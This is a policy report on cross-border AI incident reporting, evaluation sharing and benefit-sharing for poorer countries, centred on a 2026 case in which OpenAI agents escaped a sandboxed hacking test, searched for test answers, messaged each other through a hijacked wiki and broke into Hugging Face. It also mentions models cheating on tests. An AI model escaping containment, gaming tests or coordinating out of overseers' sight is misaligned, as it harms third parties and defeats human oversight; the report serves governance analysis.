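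| Channel | Who reports to whom | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, to the AI Office | A "serious incident" | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 5 days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's emergency office | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days |
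| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six companies, to each other | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous abilities | None |
| Paris Call | Signatories, which promised to share alerts | Serious incidents | None |

The EU Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that many of these terms are vague. A separate article of the Act covers incidents with "high-risk" systems, but Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, reports that the EU has postponed its main requirements for those systems.

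Under the EU's reporting duty, OpenAI has formally reported one incident but not another. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to each other. OpenAI filed an incident report, but the Commission would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company filed no formal report on the other incident, known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv noted that the law does not make clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

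California's threshold is higher. Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as an injury, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company may not know whether an event meets that description until someone has investigated it, and a main purpose of reporting is to prompt an investigation.

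The OECD has tools that governments could share. Its AI Incidents Monitor collects incidents from news coverage, and its common reporting framework sets out 29 fields for describing an incident. The European Commission wants its own reporting to align with both. A common form would make reports easier to compare, but a monitor that relies on the press misses undisclosed incidents. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) found in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that the AI Incident Database also had a gap. It held more than 2,000 reports of harm from deployed systems but did not track near misses.

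The only channel designed for governments to tell each other about AI incidents is between the United States and China. The US announced it, along with a regular dialogue on AI, after a summit in September 2026, according to "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions" (Axios, September 2026). The channel could matter a great deal because most frontier developers are in these two countries. However, it gives other countries no right to be told anything, and it is useful only if the two governments agree on what to send through it.

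### Who knew about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents built on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company whose website lets people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with their safeguards off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out and searched for the answers to the test.

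OpenAI later published a technical report on the incident. Together with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it gives most of the dates.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who heard about it outside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | Nobody, as far as the published accounts show |
| 27 June | A security alert led to the hacking test; on-call staff advised that it need not stop | Nobody, as far as the published accounts show |
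| 5–6 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software service | The maker of that software |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it | The public; Hugging Face had also told law enforcement |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack | Hugging Face |
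| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public |

Hugging Face, the victim, therefore told the public five days before OpenAI, the company responsible, did. OpenAI realised almost by accident that the two companies' incidents were the same. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled.

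It is less clear which governments knew, and when. A spokesperson said OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Two days after the disclosure, Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI had declined to comment. OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office about the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act required this but may not cover future incidents. One possible loophole is that the duty applies to models on the market, and the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

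California learned nothing through its own reporting law. In August an official from the state's emergency office told lawmakers that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The public got a fuller account from two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI voluntarily let the groups in but limited their investigation to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to examine whether its safeguards or response had been adequate. More of the earlier history came out in September, when *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (Claims Journal, 2026), a Reuters story, reported that agents had been testing the site for weaknesses since May.

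The EU's AI Office could ask companies for more than they had published. Anthropic had disclosed a similar incident, and the Office sent both it and OpenAI formal requests for information after judging their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reported that the Commission was still assessing the answers in early December and that formal investigations could open that month. Governments outside the EU that wanted the same answers mostly had to rely on what the companies published.

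### What a duty between governments would have changed

A reporting duty based on the harm itself would have changed little, because other governments would have read the news before the deadlines. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and told the public the next day. If the deadlines had run from 20 July, the EU code's five days would have ended on 25 July and California's fifteen days on 4 August.

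The result is different if the duty to report starts when agents get unintended access, whether or not they do any damage. Counting from 26 May, even the fifteen-day deadline would have expired on 10 June, a month before the break-in. Counting from 5 July, the five-day deadline would have expired on 10 July, the day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, but the fifteen-day deadline would have expired a week after they had finished. Lowering the threshold would therefore have gained far more time than shortening the deadline.

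An early report might not have prevented the break-in, though. OpenAI's own staff had seen the warning signs, and the company resumed its hacking tests on 7 July after fixing the flaws it had found. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages at the time. A foreign official reading a short report of odd behaviour on an internal server might have missed it too. Hugging Face could have acted on a warning more directly. Agents had already used its users' exposed login details in May, so it might have searched for other leaked credentials. But OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting that episode to the July attack.

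Notice between governments would have been more valuable if the target had been in another country. For at least four days, nobody outside OpenAI could have known that the attack had come from a test. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing, people would call it cyber-espionage and expect indictments or sanctions. If the agents had broken into a Chinese data platform, Beijing might reasonably have suspected the American government. A message through the US–China channel that a company had lost control of a test could have prevented a dangerous misunderstanding, but Beijing would have believed it only if the two governments had exchanged smaller reports before.

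### Reports from people other than the responsible government

International health rules no longer rely on the affected government alone to report outbreaks. By the 1990s the International Health Regulations, the World Health Organization's (WHO) binding rules on outbreaks, required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Governments often did not report outbreaks because they wanted to protect trade and tourism. SARS, a new and deadly respiratory disease, emerged in southern China in November 2002, and unofficial reports reached the WHO before China confirmed the outbreak in February 2003.

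Governments rewrote the International Health Regulations in 2005. The WHO may now act on reports from sources other than the affected government, such as doctors, journalists or other countries. It must ask the affected government to verify these reports, and that government has 24 hours to give at least an initial reply. If the government refuses to cooperate and the danger is great enough, the WHO can tell other countries what it knows. A country that finds an imported case should also report it.

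The new rules partly helped with COVID-19. On 31 December 2019, WHO staff found a notice about unexplained pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health authority, and the next day they asked China for information. Chinese officials replied on 3 January, later than the rules allow. The WHO learned of the disease without waiting for a formal notification, but it could not force China to share everything Chinese officials knew.

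A similar rule might have filled some of the gap in the biosafety record, because the 15 Parties that noticed accidental arrivals could have filed notices themselves. Some would probably still not have done so, judging by how few governments posted their illegal shipments.

For AI, this remedy suits incidents that leave traces outside the company. Hugging Face could have filed a report by 16 July without knowing who had attacked it. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered what the agents were doing on the German wiki. Some channels for such reports already exist. California Legislature's *SB 53* provides for both developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents to the emergency office. The European Commission has opened confidential channels for employees and users to report suspected violations, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens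 oversight on AI companies* (2026). Neither arrangement automatically forwards reports to other countries.

Someone would have to check the reports, because rivals could use an open channel to smear a company or a country. Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee (2024), in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, proposed an American clearing-house that would take warnings about dangerous AI abilities from companies, government testers and independent researchers, and pass them to the agencies able to respond. They estimated that 15 staff and $8 million a year could handle 100 to 1,000 reports. That works out at $8,000 to $80,000 per report, so even a modest international version would need steady funding, which the biosafety platform has often lacked.

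### Protection for those who report their own mistakes

Outsiders cannot report what happens entirely inside a company, as most of the May and June events did. Aviation has long had an answer to this problem. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood their clearance, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached pilots at other airlines.

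In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and air traffic controllers. The reports go to NASA because pilots and controllers were reluctant to confess to the regulator, which could suspend their licences. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. A pilot who reports within ten days can generally avoid a penalty for breaking a rule unintentionally, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

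The system has received more than two million reports, which is strong evidence that people will report their own errors if doing so is safe. It is hard to say how many crashes the reports prevented, because flying became safer for many other reasons. The reports also can't be used to estimate how common a mistake is, since nobody knows how many people made it and didn't report it.

AI companies also have reasons to keep quiet. After the break-in, California's attorney general opened an investigation, and in November the state sued OpenAI (Los Angeles Times, "California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards", November 2026). The EU can fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission's template provides that reporting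 an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this is much weaker than a promise not to punish an honest mistake.

If the rules drew the line where aviation does, OpenAI could have reported the early warnings (the May messages and the June alert) without fear of a penalty, but it would still have had to answer for the damage the attack did at Hugging Face. A company that reported a near miss and then changed nothing should probably lose the protection, or reporting would become an easy way to avoid responsibility.

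The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, would prefer to handle near misses voluntarily. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that broad mandatory duties would overwhelm officials with minor reports, and that companies will share less with each other if doing so can trigger a legal obligation. The Forum's six members agreed in March 2025 to exchange information on serious risks, and the Forum says this has led to concrete improvements in their safety and security.

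The Forum is right to worry about volume. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, and if each attempt counted as an incident, there would be too many reports to read. But the agreement was already in force in May 2026, when OpenAI's agents first got out, and it produced no warning that the public or other governments could see. The Forum also represents the companies that a mandatory duty would bind.

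Aviation combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. Airlines must report accidents, while pilots volunteer their near misses. Anonymity would be much harder to provide for AI reports. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands, whereas Kraprayoon and colleagues expected most early AI reports to come from five to ten companies. Readers would often guess which company had lost control of a model, so companies would have to rely mainly on legal protection. Individual employees might be easier to protect, and California's law already covers whistleblowers.

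### Which events, and which governments first

The health regulations also offer a better threshold for reporting than harm. A government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an outbreak if at least two of four conditions hold: its effects are serious, it is unusual or unexpected, it could spread internationally, and it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade.

Similar questions would have caught the May episode. Nobody had been hurt, but the agents' behaviour was unexpected, and they had reached the internet, where they could affect systems in any country. A model that cheated on a test without leaving its environment would usually meet at most the second condition, so the questions would exclude most minor reports. Arnold and Llerena make the related proposal that reporting should depend on whether information is likely to change people's understanding of the risks. They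 also suggest that a company dealing with an emergency could send a short notice first and a full report later. That would address the Forum's objection that early deadlines force companies to explain incidents before they have investigated them.

The EU is better prepared than California to pass incident reports to other countries. Arnold and Llerena point out that Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU with which they have confidentiality agreements. California's law lets officials pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but does not list foreign governments, so a report would have to go through the federal government to reach another country. A first agreement between the EU and one or two trusted governments, such as Britain's,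 would need no new treaty. It would also add little work for the office in Brussels, whose enforcement unit had 36 people when its new powers began in August 2026, according to The Next Web.

Governments would still need a reason to report incidents involving their own companies. In November 2021 South Africa promptly told the WHO about the coronavirus variant later named Omicron, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. South Africa's government complained that the bans punished it for good science. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must justify such restrictions, but nobody can force a country to lift them.

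If a government reported an AI incident and others responded by banning the company's models, the next government would probably wait for someone else to report first. A reporting agreement could ask members to consult the reporting government before they restrict a model, unless the danger is immediate. In return for reporting, it could also give the developer's government a right to take part in the investigation. The country that built an airliner already has this right when the plane crashes abroad. A government might report early if that let it join an inquiry that would otherwise proceed without it.

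## How could poorer countries take part and share in AI's benefits?

Poorer countries could take part in an exchange of AI evaluation results fairly cheaply if several of them shared a testing institute and concentrated on local questions, such as whether a model's safeguards hold in their languages. Getting a share of the money from AI would be harder, because their governments control little that AI companies can't get elsewhere. Both judgements are inferences, largely from the biodiversity record.

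### Who has a testing institute

Kenya is the only low- or middle-income country with its own seat in the International Network. India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025 but is not a member.

Kenya has also been looking for partners outside the Network. In September 2026 it signed a declaration with Anthropic on responsible AI, research and applications (Whitehead, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*, 2026). Cooperation with a developer could eventually give Kenya's institute the model access it needs. Kenya is also working with Britain, Australia and others on an AI safety declaration focused on protecting children (Capital FM Kenya, *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative*, 2026).

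Other governments want to rely less on foreign testers. Eswatini has opened a centre for AI standards, partly to reduce African businesses' dependence on outside assessments (Omelo, *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*). South Africa's president proposed in September 2026 that the BRICS group of emerging economies set up its own mechanism for evaluating AI (Whitehead, 2026, *Ramaphosa Proposes BRICS Mechanism for Independent Scientific Evaluation of AI*).

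China has gone further by promoting the World AI Cooperation Organisation, which 29 countries signed an agreement to found in July 2026. The founders include Brazil, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). If the organisation or the BRICS group starts testing models, poorer countries could get results from two groups, one that includes the United States and one that includes China. A common form for records would then matter more, because it would let officials compare what each group had found about the same model.

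### What a test costs

Published figures for what an evaluation costs an institute are hard to find, but the Network's third joint test allows a rough estimate. Singapore gave two models 156 tasks in nine languages, for a total of 2,808 runs. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) puts the price of a leading model in early 2025 at $18 for a million tokens of input plus a million of output. (A token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word.) If each run used 50,000 tokens of input and 50,000 of output, the whole test would cost about $2,500 in model use.

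People cost far more. One person spending ten minutes on each run would need 468 hours, or nearly twelve working weeks, to check them all. Somebody also has to write the tasks, translate them and build the simulated tools. A test like Britain's simulated company network needs scarcer skills, because specialists have to design a realistic network and then work out what the model did to it.

Computing power is therefore a smaller obstacle to ordinary tests of a model already on the market, and becomes less of one as prices fall. It matters more if an institute wants to run large downloadable models on its own machines. Grants for equipment alone would repeat a mistake of the biosafety training project, which left officials with computers they hardly used for biosafety. Funding a small team with secure jobs would probably do more good, although AI companies could easily hire away its best people.

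Several governments could also share one institute. *Safer together* points out that the European Union already takes part in the Network on behalf of countries without an institute, and suggests that the Network cooperate with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. A regional institute could pool staff who speak Amharic, Hausa and Kiswahili. As with any reliance on partners, a political dispute could end the arrangement.

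### What a ministry could do with somebody else's result

A country without any testers could still use a shared result if one of its offices had a decision to make. According to AISI's summary, France's evaluation institute recommends that testers with little money first settle what decision a test will inform, for whom, and which results would change it. It also recommends that they start with light tests and run deeper ones only if the light tests show something.

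Suppose Zambia's health ministry wants to give rural nurses a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Without needing a technical expert, the ministry could search a shared record of evaluation results, rule out any model that had done badly on medical questions, and name the tested version in the purchase contract so that the supplier has to announce any change.

The record probably wouldn't cover Bemba, one of Zambia's main languages. AISI reported in early 2026 that the Network's members agreed safeguards may work differently depending on where and how people use a system. So the ministry could ask two nurses to write 100 questions in Bemba and mark the answers. At three minutes an answer, the marking would take five hours in all.

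If five of the 100 answers were wrong, the true error rate would probably lie between about 2 and 11 per cent. A ministry that accepts no more than 1 per cent would reject the chatbot. But if nurses with a printed guide got 15 per cent of the same questions wrong, the ministry might reasonably buy it. The ministry could then post its own result, which Malawi could use because some people there also speak Bemba.

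An importing government is expected to use the Biosafety Clearing-House in a similar way, relying on the information that applies to it and checking the rest. This works only if the shared results are easy to understand. The Network's members also agreed that an evaluation's main findings should make sense to non-specialists, which would help a health ministry more than it would help another institute.

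### What the UN and the India summit offer

The UN's scientific panel on AI could help governments that can't interpret test results themselves. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026, and the panel is the UN's first permanent scientific body devoted to AI, according to AI4D (2026), a research network on AI for development. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reported that the members finished their first report in three months and presented it in Geneva in July.

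In September, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, the panel published a brief on it. This gave every government an account from a body that neither OpenAI nor the United States controls. But the panel's job is to assess evidence, so it depends on what companies and institutes publish.

The Geneva meeting was the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all UN members. Its co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote that countries need to build "capacity, not access alone", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that this openness gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on anything specific. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that the process cannot counter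 American and Chinese dominance, but could help other countries agree on safety baselines and negotiate together. The next Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027.

Funding has been slower to arrive. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* records that in 2024 governments asked the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options for AI capacity-building. His July 2025 report set out options for bringing every country up to a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*.

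Guterres set a $3 billion target for a global AI fund at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (UN News, 2026). He has promised recommendations for the fund. More than 20 countries, including China, have nominated centres for a UN network on AI capacity-building, according to The Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*.

The New Delhi summit's most visible result was a declaration that 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed by 21 February (New Kerala, 2026). Its practical commitments were smaller. India, Italy and Kenya agreed to develop voice-operated AI for farming, health and education in Africa, including for local languages and places with poor internet connections (The Economic Times, *India, Italy, and Kenya partner to drive sovereign AI adoption across Africa*, 2026). One project paid for four dozen academics and campaigners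 from developing countries to travel to the summit, and also addressed testing capacity (Global Network Initiative, *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026*, 2026). Travel grants are useful but, like the biosafety workshops, they do not create permanent offices.

### Five things to share

Dennis and colleagues define AI benefit-sharing as efforts to speed up other countries' access to AI's economic and social benefits. They sort proposals by what rich countries and companies would share: resources for building AI, access to finished systems, or financial proceeds. Open weights and skills are worth considering separately because they carry different risks.

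| What to share | How it could work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Company pledges, foreign aid or a global fund | Those who would pay have little reason to |
| Computing power | Subsidised or publicly owned data centres | Running costs, electricity and limits on chip exports |
| Model access | Lower prices in poorer countries | Users elsewhere can disguise their location to get the lower price |
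| Open weights | Developers publish a model's files for anyone to run | Anyone can remove the safeguards |
| Skills | Training for engineers, testers and officials | Trained people change jobs or emigrate |

Price is a barrier for individuals. In early 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, and Dennis and colleagues calculated that a year of it would take at least a fifth of the average annual income in a low-income country. At the time no leading developer adjusted its prices to local incomes. OpenAI launched a cheaper plan in India in August 2025.

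Countries that use open-weight models do not need the subscription. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes how organisations without specialised chips can download a smaller version of a model, run it on ordinary servers and adapt it to local needs. It also warns that the files that give a country this independence let people remove the model's safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) counts wider access for developing regions among the benefits of open release, but does not treat this as enough to decide whether a developer should publish a particular model. A poorer country might lose more than it gained from the release of a model that can break into well-secured networks, since criminals could run it too.

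Poorer countries don't all want the same thing. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) quotes a government official from a developing country who asked for specialised AI that lets people "use our own language". Campaign groups put more weight on ownership. In July 2026 the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance called for investment in global public computing power, on the grounds that a few American and Chinese companies control over 90 per cent of the world's AI data-centre capacity (*Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, 2026).

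Dennis and colleagues concede that markets might spread AI without any help, since prices fall quickly and most people can already use free models close to the frontier. But lower prices don't help the two billion people who, according to *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026), have no internet access.

### Need, contribution and risk

The 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity recognizes each country's sovereignty over its genetic resources, so a government can refuse a company access to a shrub until the company agrees to terms. People justify sharing AI's benefits on other grounds, most of which don't give a government anything it could withhold.

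The simplest argument for sharing AI's benefits with poorer countries is need. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits, and one person in ten lives on less than about $3 a day. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think this supports a strong claim to AI's benefits, but they note that the claim weakens once people's basic needs are met, that states rather than companies have traditionally carried the duty, and that few human rights currently depend on AI.

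Basing claims on need would also change which countries receive the money. India received most of the reported Nagoya money because it has both valuable species and offices that collect payments. Under a rule based on need, a very poor country with few species and no functioning office would come first. That seems morally better, but being poor doesn't give a country a way to make companies pay.

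The argument from contribution is closer to the biodiversity claim. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that AI developers draw on knowledge that people around the world have built up over centuries, and owe something in return. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to this type of argument on the grounds that people who merely happen to benefit from a public good don't normally owe anyone for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies actively collect public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it.

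Critics could also doubt that fishers on a remote island have contributed anything to AI. The two philosophers answer that nobody can trace individual contributions, so the fairest approach is to spread the benefits widely. Biodiversity negotiators reasoned similarly when they replaced separate contracts for digital sequences with one global fund.

The South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026) comes closest to the 1992 position. It asks governments to treat the data used to train AI as a sovereign resource. This has three problems as a basis for payment:

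- Developers have already copied most of the public internet, so a government would be asking for payment after losing control of the resource, as with gene sequences.
- A state doesn't own what its citizens write. Giving it control over their words could help a government that wants to silence them.
- If one country withheld its data, developers could train on data from others. A model would know less about that country but would otherwise work much as before.

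The claim is much stronger for data that nobody has collected yet, such as hospital scans or recordings of languages with little written text. If a company wanted a thousand hours of recorded speech in a Kenyan language, Kenya could require the speakers' consent and a contract to share the benefits. This would resemble a Nagoya permit, and the benefits would probably also be more training and joint research than cash.

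Campaigners also point to the minerals, land, energy and poorly paid labour that poorer countries supply to the AI industry. States control their minerals, but they already sell them. A government that thinks the price is too low can raise royalties or the minimum wage without a treaty on AI, although buyers may then go elsewhere.

The third ground is exposure to risk. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal for an international AI project, argues that developing countries can do little to restrain powerful technology companies and are likely to suffer some of the worst damage from dangerous systems. The Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance want AI cooperation to follow the climate treaties' principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which all countries have duties but those that contributed more to the problem do more to solve it.

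Exposure to risk is a good reason to give a country warnings, test results, defensive tools and perhaps compensation for harm, but a weaker reason to give it a share of profits. Richer countries are exposed too. In September 2026 Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Exposure supports a right to be told about a hazard, as under the biodiversity convention's Cartagena Protocol, more than a right to be paid, as under its Nagoya Protocol.

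Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that no single argument shows that everyone has a claim to benefit from advanced technology, but that several together do. This may persuade readers without changing what companies do. But poorer countries control access to their own markets and public contracts. Large ones, such as India, Brazil and Indonesia, could ask for something in return for that access, while small ones would need to negotiate as part of a group.

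Poorer countries also have some leverage because the United States and China are rivals and each wants partners. Chatham House says other countries face a difficult choice between proprietary American systems and open Chinese ones. Dennis and colleagues note that an American partnership on AI pledged $100 million in 2024 for capacity-building and access in developing countries, and that China promised infrastructure and access to AI products. The American pledge is nearly twice the total governments have reported receiving under the Nagoya Protocol.

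### A levy of 0.1 per cent

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter..." (Fortune, November 2026). A levy at the Cali Fund's rate of 0.1 per cent of revenue would have raised $17 million from that quarter alone. That is about a third of all the money reported under the Nagoya Protocol, and about 2,400 times what the Cali Fund had received by October 2026.

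Splitting $17 million equally among 130 low- and middle-income countries would give each about $130,000, nearly three times the grant each country received to learn to use the Biosafety Clearing-House. If the levy continued at that rate all year, each country would have over $500,000, which could pay for a small testing team.

It would still be small next to the UN's $3 billion target. Four such quarters would raise $68 million, and at that rate the fund would take 44 years to reach the target. Guterres pointed out that $3 billion is less than 1 per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue, which implies a company with sales of more than $300 billion. At 0.1 per cent of revenue, ten companies of that size would have to pay for a year to raise $3 billion.

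Basing the levy on profit instead of revenue would greatly change how much it raises. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, so it would have owed nothing under the Cali Fund's alternative rate of 1 per cent of profit. Fast-growing AI companies spend heavily on computing, so a profit-based levy might raise nothing for years and then a large amount.

A voluntary levy could easily raise almost nothing on either basis, as the Cali Fund's $7,085 suggests. AI companies would have much the same reasons not to contribute, and Dennis and colleagues add that giving profits away could conflict with directors' legal duties to shareholders. Flu vaccine manufacturers pay the WHO because they need its virus samples, but an AI company can already use the public data it wants.

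Early promises to share AI profits may not last. The Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal, would have AI companies commit to donating part of their profits above a very high threshold, before any of them knew whether it would reach that level. OpenAI had a similar arrangement, which capped investors' returns so that any excess would go to its non-profit arm. It dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025, and the non-profit received about a quarter of the company instead. That stake could be worth far more than any levy, but the non-profit decides how much to spend in poorer countries.

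A fund for AI would have fewer companies to persuade than the Cali Fund, which needs payments from many companies in many industries. A handful of developers earn most of the revenue from frontier models. If one of them paid, the fund would be a success by biodiversity standards, and the others might then find it awkward to refuse. But with so few developers, a few refusals would leave the fund empty.

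Governments could make payment compulsory. The countries where developers are based could tax them and increase foreign aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) favours taxes on AI use, designed to benefit countries whether or not they host the computing. Poorer countries could tax use within their own borders without asking a foreign parliament, but their users might end up paying higher prices.

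### One bargain or two?

Governments could negotiate safety and benefits together, so that a country that shares test results and reports incidents also gets money or access to AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals for a treaty and finds that sharing AI resources could attract countries that aren't at the frontier. Without such a reward, a government may see safety rules as an obstacle to its AI industry and stay out.

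The biosafety record gives some evidence that funding and other benefits encourage poorer countries to take part. Governments filed more national reports on time in 2026, when the Global Environment Facility paid to help eligible countries prepare them. Nearly every country joined the 1992 Convention, but fewer might have done so if it had offered poorer countries only conservation duties.

The argument against tying information sharing to benefits is that a dispute over money can delay safety information that everybody needs. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of the deadly H5N1 bird flu virus to the WHO's laboratories, because it expected companies to use them for vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Scientists could no longer see early how the virus was changing in one of the worst-affected countries. The WHO's members did not agree on the influenza framework until 2011.

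Supporters of linkage can reasonably cite this case too, since Indonesia would probably have got nothing if it had sent samples and simply asked for benefits in return. But the world was lucky that H5N1 did not start spreading easily between people in those four years. Linkage also delayed the WHO's 2025 Pandemic Agreement. Governments could not open it for signature until they had settled the annex on sharing pathogens and benefits, so the undisputed parts had to wait as well.

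The biodiversity treaties mostly kept biosafety and benefit-sharing apart. Governments argued over the Nagoya Protocol for six years, and over sharing the benefits from digital genetic sequences for longer. The Biosafety Clearing-House kept accepting records throughout because the Cartagena Protocol doesn't depend on the outcome of either dispute, and the gaps in those records have other causes.

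Linkage could also harm the countries it is meant to help. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could use benefits to pressure recipients, or withdraw them after a country has come to rely on them. Some clean-energy projects under the Kyoto climate treaty came with restrictive patent and licensing terms that made it harder for recipients to adapt the technology. The United States might also refuse a combined deal. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the White House science adviser told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

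An AI exchange would avoid most of these problems if it paid only for what poorer countries need to take part, such as testers' salaries, translation and model access for their institutes, and left profit-sharing to a separate negotiation. Half a million dollars a year for each country is much easier to ask for than a share of AI's profits, and the countries that pay would get tests in return, in languages their own institutes don't cover.

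Countries should receive warnings about incidents whether or not they have posted anything on the exchange. The United States shares data on objects in orbit with other governments, including China's, to prevent satellite collisions, because a collision would scatter debris in everyone's path. An AI agent that has escaped from a test can also do damage indiscriminately, and the next hospital network it reaches may be in a country that has posted nothing.
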